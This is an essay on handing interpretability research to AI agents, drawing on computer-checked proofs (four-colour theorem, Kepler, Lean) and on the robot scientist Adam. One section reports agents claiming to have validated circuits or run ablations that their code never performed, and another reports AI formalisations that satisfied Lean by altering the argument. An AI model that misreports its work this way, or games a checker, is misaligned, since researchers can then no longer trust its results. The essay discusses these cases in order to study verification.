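# What robot scientists, computer proofs and AI-driven biology teach about delegating interpretability research to AI

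## What is handed over when machines do research, and what interpretability work consists of

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems. The engineers who build a network choose how it learns but not what it learns. What it learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers, and interpretability researchers experiment on the network to find out which parts do what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives safety as a leading motive, because a network can pass tests of its behaviour while the process behind that behaviour remains unknown.

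AI systems now do some interpretability research. An *interpretability agent* is an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on a neural network and writes explanations of the network's parts. Mathematicians and biologists have delegated research to machines for much longer, and have had to decide who sets the hypotheses, who checks the results and what makes a result acceptable. Whether their answers suit interpretability depends on which parts of the work the machine takes over, so this section first describes that work.

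### One sentence and one attention head

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

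GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads* and a block of artificial neurons. These heads and blocks are the network's *components*. The network keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text, and each component reads from these lists and adds its output to them. An attention head moves information between words. It computes a weight for each earlier word, then takes information from the heavily weighted ones and adds it to the current word's list. After the last layer, the network turns the final word's list into a score for every possible next word.

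Head 9 in layer 9 (both counts start at zero) puts most of its weight on "Mary" when the network processes the final "to". Wang and colleagues guessed that the head copies the name it puts weight on, and called it a "name mover" head. But a heavy weight proves little, since the information a head takes from "Mary" could be useless, or later layers might not use it.

The standard way to find out is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input. A researcher runs the network on the Mary sentence, runs it again on a sentence with three unrelated names, and saves what head 9.9 produced the second time. Then comes a third run, on the Mary sentence again, with the saved output in place of the head's own. The effect of the head is a subtraction:

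effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M is any single number that measures success, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". A large positive effect means that the network depended on the head. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, which patches only chosen routes out of a head, and found that three heads, including head 9.9, stood out as pushing the answer towards "Mary".

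That showed that the head matters, but not that it copies names. So they simulated what each head would output if it put all its weight on a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring words. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Name movers rely on other heads to keep them from copying "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass that signal on, and the name movers then attend to the remaining name. A group of components that together perform a task like this is a *circuit*. This one has 26 heads of seven kinds. The researchers were surprised to find backup heads, which normally do not copy the name but began to do so when the name movers were disabled. Removing an important component can therefore have only a modest effect.

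Besides heads, researchers study *features*. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for a concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time.

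Researchers often test a feature by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the network's internal activity and watching how the output changes. For example, a researcher who suspects that a direction represents the name Mary could add it while the network processes a sentence about other people, and count how often the network outputs "Mary". Success would show that the direction affects the output, but not that the network keeps the concept only there. Barez and colleagues give this warning about a well-known direction for refusing requests.

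### Seven steps, and who takes each

Research of this kind divides into seven steps: choosing the question, fixing the hypothesis space (the set of possible answers that a person or machine searches), proposing hypotheses, designing tests, running them, interpreting the results, and accepting or rejecting the conclusion. The middle steps are familiar from work on robot scientists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes machines that form hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs. King built the first such machine, Adam.

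The two ends of the list, the hypothesis space and acceptance, are easier to overlook. On the hypothesis space, King writes, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." On acceptance, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which proposes a scale of research autonomy, rates authority over validation separately from control of the workflow and execution of the tasks. That separation seems right, because a machine can do every experiment in a project and still have no say in whether anyone believes the results.

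In 2022 people took all seven steps for head 9.9. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, put the same head in front of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic. The work divided like this:

| Step | In the name-copying example | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | What does head 9.9 do in this task? | A person |
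| Fixing the hypothesis space | Roles that a single head could play, in a few sentences of English | A person, through the instructions and tools |
| Proposing hypotheses | "It promotes whoever is not giving", and rivals | The agent |
| Designing tests | Sentences with other verbs, swapped names, three people | The agent, with patching compulsory |
| Running tests | Patching, attention weights, word scores | Ordinary software, at the agent's request |
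| Interpreting results | If "Mary" loses probability, the head was helping | The agent, under written rules |
| Accepting or rejecting | Is this what the head does? | People, who choose the standard |

The agent does a good deal here. It began by noticing that the head put weights of 0.81 to 0.87 on the person who was not giving anything. It then wrote down five hypotheses. One tied the head to acts of giving, another had it find "the other person" whatever the verb, and a third reduced it to a habit of picking names near the start of the sentence. To separate them the agent made up new sentences, such as one in which Sarah and Michael go to the park and Sarah talks to somebody. Across all the tasks in the study it averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of this for each component. (The model could also recite the published circuit from memory, so the run is better evidence of how the work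 divides than of the agent's skill.)

People had also made less visible choices beforehand that shaped the answer. They supplied the list of 18 heads to explain, which covered six kinds but left out the backup heads, so no run investigated a backup head. They also supplied written rules for interpreting results. These give two explanations for when patching a head changes nothing: the head has no influence on the answer, or both sentences gave it the same information. Wang and colleagues had found a third explanation, that another head takes over its role, which an agent following the instructions faithfully could miss.

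In the last step, the agent decides when to stop. It stopped after concluding that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action. It added that the head carries structural information and not the identity of a particular person, because patching had not transferred specific names. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the head copies names. The two accounts overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If the head copies names, patching in its output from a sentence about Anna should raise the score of "Anna", while on the agent's account it should not. Somebody has to decide whether the agent has confirmed the older claim, corrected it or made a mistake. Haklay and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, match the explanations, but they chose the published human explanations as the standard.

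Other systems divide the work between people and machines a little differently. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which starts from a request in plain language, such as one for features related to Spanish. It searches for candidate features itself, so the person no longer has to say where to look. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that should not, scores the outcome on seven measures, and revises the hypothesis. Steering is an optional check. People still make the request, and they chose the measures and tools.

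King would place systems like these near level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. At that level, a machine selects, runs and analyses experiments, while people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries. King also thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, gives people a similar role. Even when an agent runs the whole experimental loop, people set the direction, review progress, verify correctness and decide what is worth publishing.

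### Why hand the work over, and what holds it back

The most obvious reason to delegate is the amount of work. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads, and the 2022 study explained what 26 of them do on one type of sentence. Sparse autoencoders have since extracted millions of features from larger models, more than any research group will go through by hand.

Interpretability also suits machines. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued in a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the field is a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of the experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent needs a model and some computing power but no laboratory. Many of the claims are about causes, which a researcher can test by removing a component and observing the effect. The software already exists, and Tan pointed out that general coding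 agents would look for a circuit in a model if told to.

Tan said in the same talk that by 2025 the bottleneck was reviewing and trusting agents' experiments, rather than getting agents to run them. In one of Tan's examples, from a task much like the Mary sentence, the agent reported that it had validated its circuit, but its code never ran the network. The code only checked whether each component appeared on a list the agent already had. In other cases, agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, but their code contained no such experiment.

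A reader of the written report could not notice this. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the project in Tan's talk, measured how long proper checking takes. Three of the researchers reviewed 30 pieces of interpretability work, by agents and by people, trying to reproduce each one and testing whether its findings held in new cases. Each piece took 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, one reviewer would need more than a working year to check a thousand agent reports, and an agent can write that many far faster. Reading a report without running its code is quicker but less reliable. The team's automated reviewer agreed with the human experts more than 80% of the time when it could execute the code, and about 45% when it could not.

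Tan concluded that automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is also partly automated, but admitted that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator. Another machine could check the evaluator, but researchers will eventually have to decide that a certain kind of check is enough.

### Four trust arrangements

A *trust arrangement* is a field's rule for who or what must check a machine's result before the field accepts it. Mathematics and biology have produced at least four views of what that rule should be.

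One view is that a machine may search for an answer by any method, however opaque, as long as a small, well-understood program checks every step of the result. Mathematicians work this way with proof assistants such as Lean and Coq. A second view comes from work on robot scientists, laboratory systems such as Adam and its successor Eve. On this view, the machine can run the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment while people confirm its findings by separate means. Much of today's AI-driven biology follows a third view, in which the machine proposes a structure, a molecule or an explanation and people run the experiments that decide whether it is right. Many mathematicians hold a fourth view, which concerns the purpose of research as much as its reliability. They think people should still choose the questions and understand the answers, even where a machine can supply a correct answer without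 them.

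## Machines search and a small program checks, as in computer proofs

On the first of the four views, only the final check matters. A machine can guess, search blindly for weeks or follow reasoning that nobody could reconstruct, as long as it delivers a proof that spells out every step.

The view relies on the fact that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. It takes a while to find the prime factors of 8,633 by hand, but only a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 equals 8,633.

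A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Coq or Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Lean*, a set of slides on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, contains a small example. A number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. Lean accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, whether a person or a machine suggested it. According to the slides, "You only need to trust the small kernel," which is the part of Lean that does the final check. The kernel is Lean's *trusted checker*, the part that has to be correct before anyone can rely on the verdicts.

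*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes HOL Light, a proof assistant with ten basic rules of inference, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines of code. In HOL Light a theorem is a special type of data, and only the kernel can create data of that type. Any other program, even a badly written one, can propose steps, but the kernel creates a theorem only by applying its own rules. A bug outside the kernel can therefore make a proof attempt fail, but it should not produce a false theorem.

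That would solve one problem Tan found with interpretability agents, whose reports described experiments that their code never ran. A kernel checks the steps of a proof rather than a report of them, and it rejects the proof if a step is missing.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852, while colouring a map of the English counties, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours always seemed to be enough to keep neighbours different. The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough for every map on a flat surface, counting regions as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border and not just a corner. Georges Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), and Carrie Rutherford, in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (2026), both present the eventual proof as the repair of a famous failed one.

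Both proofs begin with Euler's formula. If a map has N corners, E borders and F regions (counting the outside as a region), then

N − E + F = 2

It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at each corner. At any other corner, one can cover the corner with a small new region, colour the new map, and then delete the extra region. Every border has two ends and every corner takes three of them, so 3N = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border is also a side of two regions, so 2E is the total number of sides, and the average number per region is

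2E / F = 6 − 12/F

For a cube, with six faces, this gives four, and for a football with 32 patches it gives 5.625. The average stays below six however large the map is, so every map has at least one region with five sides or fewer.

Alfred Kempe, a barrister and amateur mathematician, based a proof on this in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and took one of those with the fewest regions, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. He removed a region with five sides or fewer, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to put the region back. If the region has three neighbours, at least one of the four colours is left for it.

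If the missing region has four neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, no colour is left for it. Kempe's idea was to free a colour by swapping two colours in part of the map. The regions that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green regions form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout this chain keeps the colouring valid. If the chain does not include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If it does, the chain and the missing region form a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No chain of blue and yellow regions can cross that loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees blue.

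This method fails for a pentagon. Its five neighbours share four colours, so one colour appears twice, and Kempe needed two swaps in a row to remove it. Each swap works by itself, but the first can change the chains that the second relies on. Kempe's proof stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map in 1890 in which this happens.

The correct proof keeps Kempe's plan but replaces the single pentagon with larger groups of regions, called *configurations*. A configuration is *reducible* if a smallest counterexample cannot contain it, because one could shrink the configuration, colour the smaller map, and then use swaps to adjust that colouring until it fits the original. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four pentagons is reducible. The proof needs a list of reducible configurations such that every smallest counterexample must contain at least one. Since a smallest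 counterexample cannot contain any reducible configuration, no counterexample exists.

Mathematicians show that a list is complete in this sense by *discharging*, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. They give each region a charge equal to 6 minus its number of sides, so a pentagon has +1, a hexagon 0 and a seven-sided region −1. The formula above implies that the charges always add up to 12. They then move charge between neighbouring regions by fixed rules, which leaves the total unchanged.

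Rutherford gives a small example. Kempe's sound arguments show that a smallest counterexample has no region with fewer than five sides. Suppose that no pentagon touches a hexagon or another pentagon, and let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit of charge to every neighbour with seven or more sides. Every pentagon then has five such neighbours and gives away all its charge. Hexagons stay at zero. A seven-sided region starts at −1 and can touch at most three pentagons, since pentagons never touch each other, so it ends at −0.4 or lower. Larger regions end even lower. No region ends with a positive charge, yet the total is 12, which is impossible. So some pentagon must touch a hexagon or another pentagon. The full proof works the same way, with many more rules and much larger configurations.

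Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois finished such a proof in June 1976. A computer spent about 1,200 hours checking that each of the 1,936 configurations on their list was reducible. People did the discharging by hand, going through some ten thousand neighbourhoods of regions with positive charge. Lawrence Paulson recounts in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work.

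According to Rutherford, the hand-checked parts of the proof contained more errors than the machine-checked parts, although critics had worried mostly about the computer program. All the errors were repairable. In the mid-1990s, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas reduced the list to 633 configurations and used programs to check both halves of the proof. The work for each configuration depends on the size of the ring of regions around it. A ring of 14 regions, the largest in the proof, has about 20 million cases to consider, and 137 of the 633 configurations have a ring of this size.

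### How Gonthier left people only the statement to read

Most mathematicians were satisfied by then, but the proof still depended on code that nobody could check by reading. Running it again was little help because, as Gonthier pointed out, repeated runs on the same input cannot reveal programmer error, which is the most common kind. If a programmer has written a condition wrongly and the program skips some colourings as a result, it will skip them every time and print the same result.

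A better way is to prove that the program is correct. In 2000 Gonthier did this in Coq for part of the 1990s code. Such a proof needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what is to be proved or tested. Here it would be something like "if the program answers yes, the configuration is reducible". The proof succeeded, but Gonthier then had to ask whether the specification was right. The definition of "reducible" in Coq might differ slightly from what the written argument needed, and Coq could not detect any mismatch because that argument was on paper.

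Gonthier concluded that the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem. Once the whole argument is in Coq, every intermediate statement, including the one about the program, has to support the next step, or the proof fails there. No later step tests the theorem itself, so people have to read its statement.

Gonthier completed the Coq proof of the four colour theorem in 2005. He proved once that a checking program never calls a configuration reducible when it is not, then had Coq run the program on each of the 633 configurations, so he did not have to write out a step for each of the 20 million cases. The computation, which people had distrusted, was the easiest part to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory, which mathematicians normally settle with a picture and an appeal to common knowledge, took a few years.

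Gonthier's team first proved a version of the four-colour theorem about *hypermaps*, a combinatorial stand-in for maps. They then realised that a sceptic would have to work through about 5,000 lines of definitions to see that this was really the four-colour theorem. So they also proved the familiar version, about regions of the plane. Its statement rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

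A mathematician can read and judge 140 lines. For example, the definition of "adjacent" has to exclude regions that touch only at a corner. Otherwise a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, because all the slices meet in the middle. The definition of "region" has to require a single piece, since countries with detached provinces can need more than four colours. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier invites people to read the other 60,000 or so lines "for insight or even entertainment" but leaves it to Coq to check that they are correct.

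One still has to trust Coq, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor. Gonthier answers that none of these is specific to map colouring. People use them for many other jobs every day, so their faults are more likely to be noticed than a fault in a program written for one theorem, which may never show. Coq can also write out the chain of logical steps for a different program to check.

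### Kepler's conjecture and the referees who gave up

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that nobody can pack balls of equal size more tightly than in the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 (about 74%) of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long text with large computer calculations, and the *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees.

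Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review of the proof went on for years, until the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The referees had tested many specific claims, and each proved essentially correct. This gave them "a strong degree of conviction", but they did not certify the whole proof. The journal adopted a policy that it might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line.

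Human checking can't do much better than this with a proof of that kind. The referees were experts with years to check it, and they came to believe the result but could not vouch for it.

Hales had meanwhile lost patience, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof that would make the referees unnecessary. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi completed it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. The proof scripts are about half a million lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the proof also depends on nearly a thousand inequalities, which take about 5,000 hours of processor time to check. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, have run all the checks.

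The contributors worked in different styles, and some hardly knew each other's part of the project. Hales writes that any formal proof of a lemma helped, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". This is the first view in its purest form. The contributors in 2014 were people with some software to help them, but Hales's standard doesn't require a proof to come from a person.

Flyspeck's authors took trouble over the statement as well. Theirs says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds the centres of at most

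πr³/√18 + cr²

balls. To see that this is Kepler's conjecture, note that the container has r³ times the volume of one ball. Dividing by r³ therefore gives the share of space that the balls fill, which is at most π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as the container grows. The authors chose this form deliberately, to keep the theory of volume out of the statement and make it easier to read.

The formalisation corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, in the hardest estimate of the original text. Hales and colleagues claim only that the theorem is true, not that the 1998 proof is free of errors, because they had rewritten the argument to suit the computer. There is also a smaller gap, because the team proved one part, a classification of possible counterexamples, in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and then brought it into HOL Light as an assumption. Somebody has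 to make sure that the statement means the same thing in both systems.

### From eleven years to one day

In both of these projects, people worked out the argument and did most of the translation into formal language. By 2026, AI systems were doing both tasks. In July, OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in the same branch of mathematics as map colouring. Sixty-four AI agents working in parallel had found the proof, which came with a Lean version. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports ten more results, which cost roughly $2,000 in total to find. The model that found them then formalised each one in Lean.

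On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. This omission would be serious in most kinds of research, but on this view it matters very little for any result with a complete Lean proof, because readers can inspect the proof and the search was never part of the evidence.

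Later that month, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle through all directions. According to Yang Liang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, whereas Flyspeck had taken eleven years.

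OpenAI published both on 26 October, after spending part of the preceding week asking outside experts how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups of people to understand the results. The complaint that machine proofs explain nothing is part of the fourth view, but even OpenAI seems to accept that checking was only part of the job.

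In the same announcement, the results in mathematics and computer science came with Lean proofs, but the third, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, did not. Without one, checking the result depended on human reviewers, as it had at the *Annals* in 1998. Yang reports that physicists, including a Nobel laureate, were reviewing it.

October's release also provides some evidence that the Lean proofs matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that OpenAI had to retract three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had a Lean version. Three cases are not many, but Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a wrong sign, which a tired referee can miss.

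### Can the checker be wrong?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed this approach since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a formal check is no substitute. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton renew the argument against OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution". One of their objections is that if a program has to check the proof, something has to check the program, and so on.

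The objection has some force. Lean's kernel had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let a false theorem through, and de Moura published a post-mortem in August 2026. Hales and colleagues thought HOL Light was extremely unlikely ever to certify a falsehood, unless a user set out to attack it. Machines that search for anything the kernel will accept could behave a lot like such users.

Still, the regress is much shorter than it sounds, because experts can study a small kernel closely and run the same proof through several kernels written by different people. Mark Adams exported the main part of Flyspeck to a separate system, HOL Zero, which confirmed it. A false theorem would then pass only if both systems had matching faults. The social process has also failed at times. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years, and twelve referees could not reach a verdict on Hales's.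 Kernels have the better record at checking whether a proof follows the rules, though that is all they check.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is harder to answer. A kernel checks that the steps prove the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one people had in mind. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to humans to deal with.

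It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts the definition.

This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will get past the kernel, and the failure will lead people to recheck the definition. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it has remained unproven since the eighteenth century. Karazoupis's version covers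 even numbers from 6 upwards and replaces the requirement that the sum equal the target with a subtraction. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0.

With that change, the primes 3 and 3 count as adding up to every target, including 20 and a million. The proof passed all six kernel checks run by an online tool. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets with ordinary arithmetic, the pair was wrong for every one except 6. The kernels had worked correctly, but the true theorem they checked is not Goldbach's conjecture.

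That was a demonstration, and the statement was short enough that anyone who knows Lean could spot the trick. OpenAI's October release has unplanned examples. Of the 290 papers there with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the file proved more, but someone who saw "comes with Lean code" next to the title could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the whole result.

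The obvious remedy is to read the formal statement, as Gonthier intended. But when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the October results four days after their release, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), they found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results and no confirmation from anyone that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Some statements have also become very long. Fermat's theorem takes a couple of lines to state, even though Anthropic's formal proof of it has 13 million. But one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because Lean's main library does not yet contain the concepts the conjecture uses. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. In that proof, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, in a library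 that an AI wrote. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

The post suggests that the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom proved it. The theorem lists every finite simple group, so if one of the definitions were wrong, the list would probably be wrong too and the proof would fail. This reasoning covers mistakes of the Fermat kind, but not the Goldbach kind, where the mistake is what makes the proof possible.

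*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that a proof Lean accepts may differ from the written proof that people read. An AI that has to turn a written argument into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, so it can succeed by changing the argument. The paper reports that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

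That theorem is about all possible texts, so it does not prevent a competent mathematician from checking one particular statement. If that statement is right, the theorem being proved is true whichever argument led to it. But readers have no assurance that the prose is correct, so they may come away with a wrong idea of why the theorem holds. Mathematicians can live with that for a while, but it would be a worse problem in a field like interpretability, where the explanation is often the result itself.

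### What the results mean

A correct proof of the right statement can still leave the most important question open. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Three of the papers support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth presents a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattice problems, with a running time that grows far more slowly than exponentially.

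Banks, governments and software companies were already moving to lattice-based standards and needed to know whether those standards were still safe. They could not learn this from the Lean proofs. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, addressed the question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but still advised everyone to continue the move.

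For the first of these judgements, the panel had to compare the theorem with the systems people actually use. The second is a forecast, and the third weighs one risk against another. Lean files don't contain judgements like these, so the panel would still have been necessary with a more careful formalisation.

The machine can do the whole search, by any method. The checker then determines whether the proof is correct, and its result doesn't depend on the machine's confidence or a mathematician's reputation. In terms of the seven steps of research in the previous section, people choose the question and specify exactly what would count as an answer. After that, they don't need to be involved until there is a theorem to interpret and they can judge its significance.

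Reading only the specification is much less work for people than reviewing everything, as long as the specification stays short. Gonthier's readers had 140 lines to judge instead of 60,000. For the classification of finite simple groups, readers have 5,600 lines, and for a release of several hundred papers they have several hundred statements. Each statement needs a reader who knows both the subject and Lean. This work is easier than refereeing, but there is more of it every month, and no kernel can do it. An interpretability agent could work this way only if somebody could first state a claim about a network as exactly as Gonthier defined "adjacent".

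## Machines run the experiments and people confirm them, as with Adam and Eve

Lean's kernel can check whether a proof follows the rules, but biology has no equivalent check. An experiment can go perfectly and still lead to a false conclusion, because something other than the supposed cause may have produced the result. Biologists who hand research to machines therefore need another way to decide what to believe.

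The work on robot scientists suggests that a machine can run the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment by itself, on two conditions. The machine has to record every step, so that anyone can trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it. People also have to confirm some of the conclusions by a *direct test*, an experiment that measures the claimed cause itself, when the machine had only indirect evidence of it.

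People need to confirm only some of the machine's conclusions, because the machine would save little work if every conclusion needed a second experiment by hand. The same procedure produces all the conclusions, so when a few pass a direct test, that is also evidence for the untested ones.

A robot can log every detail of an experiment as it works, with almost no extra effort. People are reluctant to write everything down and make mistakes when they do, as noted in a 2018 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

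### How Adam looked for missing genes

King's team built Adam to study baker's yeast. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King writes that one of the two main motives for building a robot scientist is to understand science better, because building one forces people to decide concretely how abstract ideas relate to physical things.

A yeast cell lives by chains of chemical reactions, and most of these need an *enzyme*, a protein that speeds up the reaction. One or more genes code for each enzyme. For some reactions, biologists were fairly sure that yeast has the enzyme but did not know which gene codes for it. They call such an enzyme an orphan, and Adam's job was to find the gene.

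The team gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites (small molecules). In the model, each enzyme links the metabolites it consumes to the ones it makes. A program can then work out whether the yeast can still make everything it needs from its food after an enzyme is deleted. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the team's 2009 report, the model was as good as the best models of another standard type at predicting which deletions kill the yeast.

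Adam formed its hypotheses in a fixed order:

1. It listed the reactions in the model that had no known gene.
2. It kept those whose loss should interfere with growth.
3. It looked up genes that make the same class of enzyme in other organisms.
4. It searched the yeast genome for genes with a similar sequence.
5. It proposed that these genes make the missing enzyme.

Genes with similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and often still do the same job. For example, the enzyme 2A2OA carries out one step in yeast's production of lysine, an amino acid. The only gene labelled as making this enzyme in Adam's database came from a rat. Three yeast genes resemble it, so Adam had three hypotheses about which gene makes the enzyme in yeast.

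To test a hypothesis, Adam used a *deletion strain*, which is yeast that lacks the gene in question. If the gene makes the missing enzyme, the strain should respond unusually to metabolites close to that reaction. Adam chose metabolites no more than two reactions away and compared two differences. In simplified form:

effect = (deletion strain with metabolite − deletion strain without) − (normal yeast with metabolite − normal yeast without)

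Each term measures growth. The inner subtractions are there because a deletion strain may grow slowly for unrelated reasons, and the outer one because an extra nutrient may help any yeast.

Each of the four combinations filled 24 of the 96 wells on a plate, in a layout that stopped a well's position from biasing the result. Robot arms moved the plates between incubators and readers for up to five days, and the readers measured the cloudiness of each well at least every half hour. Adam collected about 6.6 million measurements. A technician only had to refill supplies and remove waste, but the team recommended keeping one nearby because the system was "brittle".

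Adam then tested whether a difference was real. It trained a classifier to tell the deletion strain's response from that of normal yeast, and compared the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy when the wells were labelled at random. The random labels are a *null model*, which shows what a method reports when there is nothing to find. A P value of 0.05 means that random labels do as well one time in twenty.

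People had fixed the hypothesis space in which Adam worked. Every hypothesis had the form "gene G makes enzyme E". People had also written the model, chosen the database (mostly a public one, which they froze in October 2006), picked the method for comparing sequences and stocked the metabolites. Adam could not suggest that the model lacked a reaction, or that a gene controls other genes and makes no enzyme. Within those limits, no one had to do any further thinking. The team also had Adam repeat an earlier project in which a semi-automatic prototype had rediscovered known genes over several cycles of experiment. Adam did slightly better.

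### Twenty hypotheses and an accidental control

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. When the team compared the results with the published literature, the hypotheses sorted like this:

| What earlier research said about the gene | Supported by Adam at P < 0.05 | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the enzyme | 5 | 1 (MEU1) |
| It has another role that could explain the change in growth | 1 (BCY1) | 0 |
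| No previous evidence for the hypothesis | 12 | 1 |

The twelve new conclusions are the main result, but much of the reason to believe them comes from an unplanned check, shown in the top row. Other researchers had already found the genes for six of the supposed orphans, but those findings were missing from Adam's database. The six therefore served as a *positive control*, a set of cases with known answers that shows whether a method finds them, and Adam found five of the six answers.

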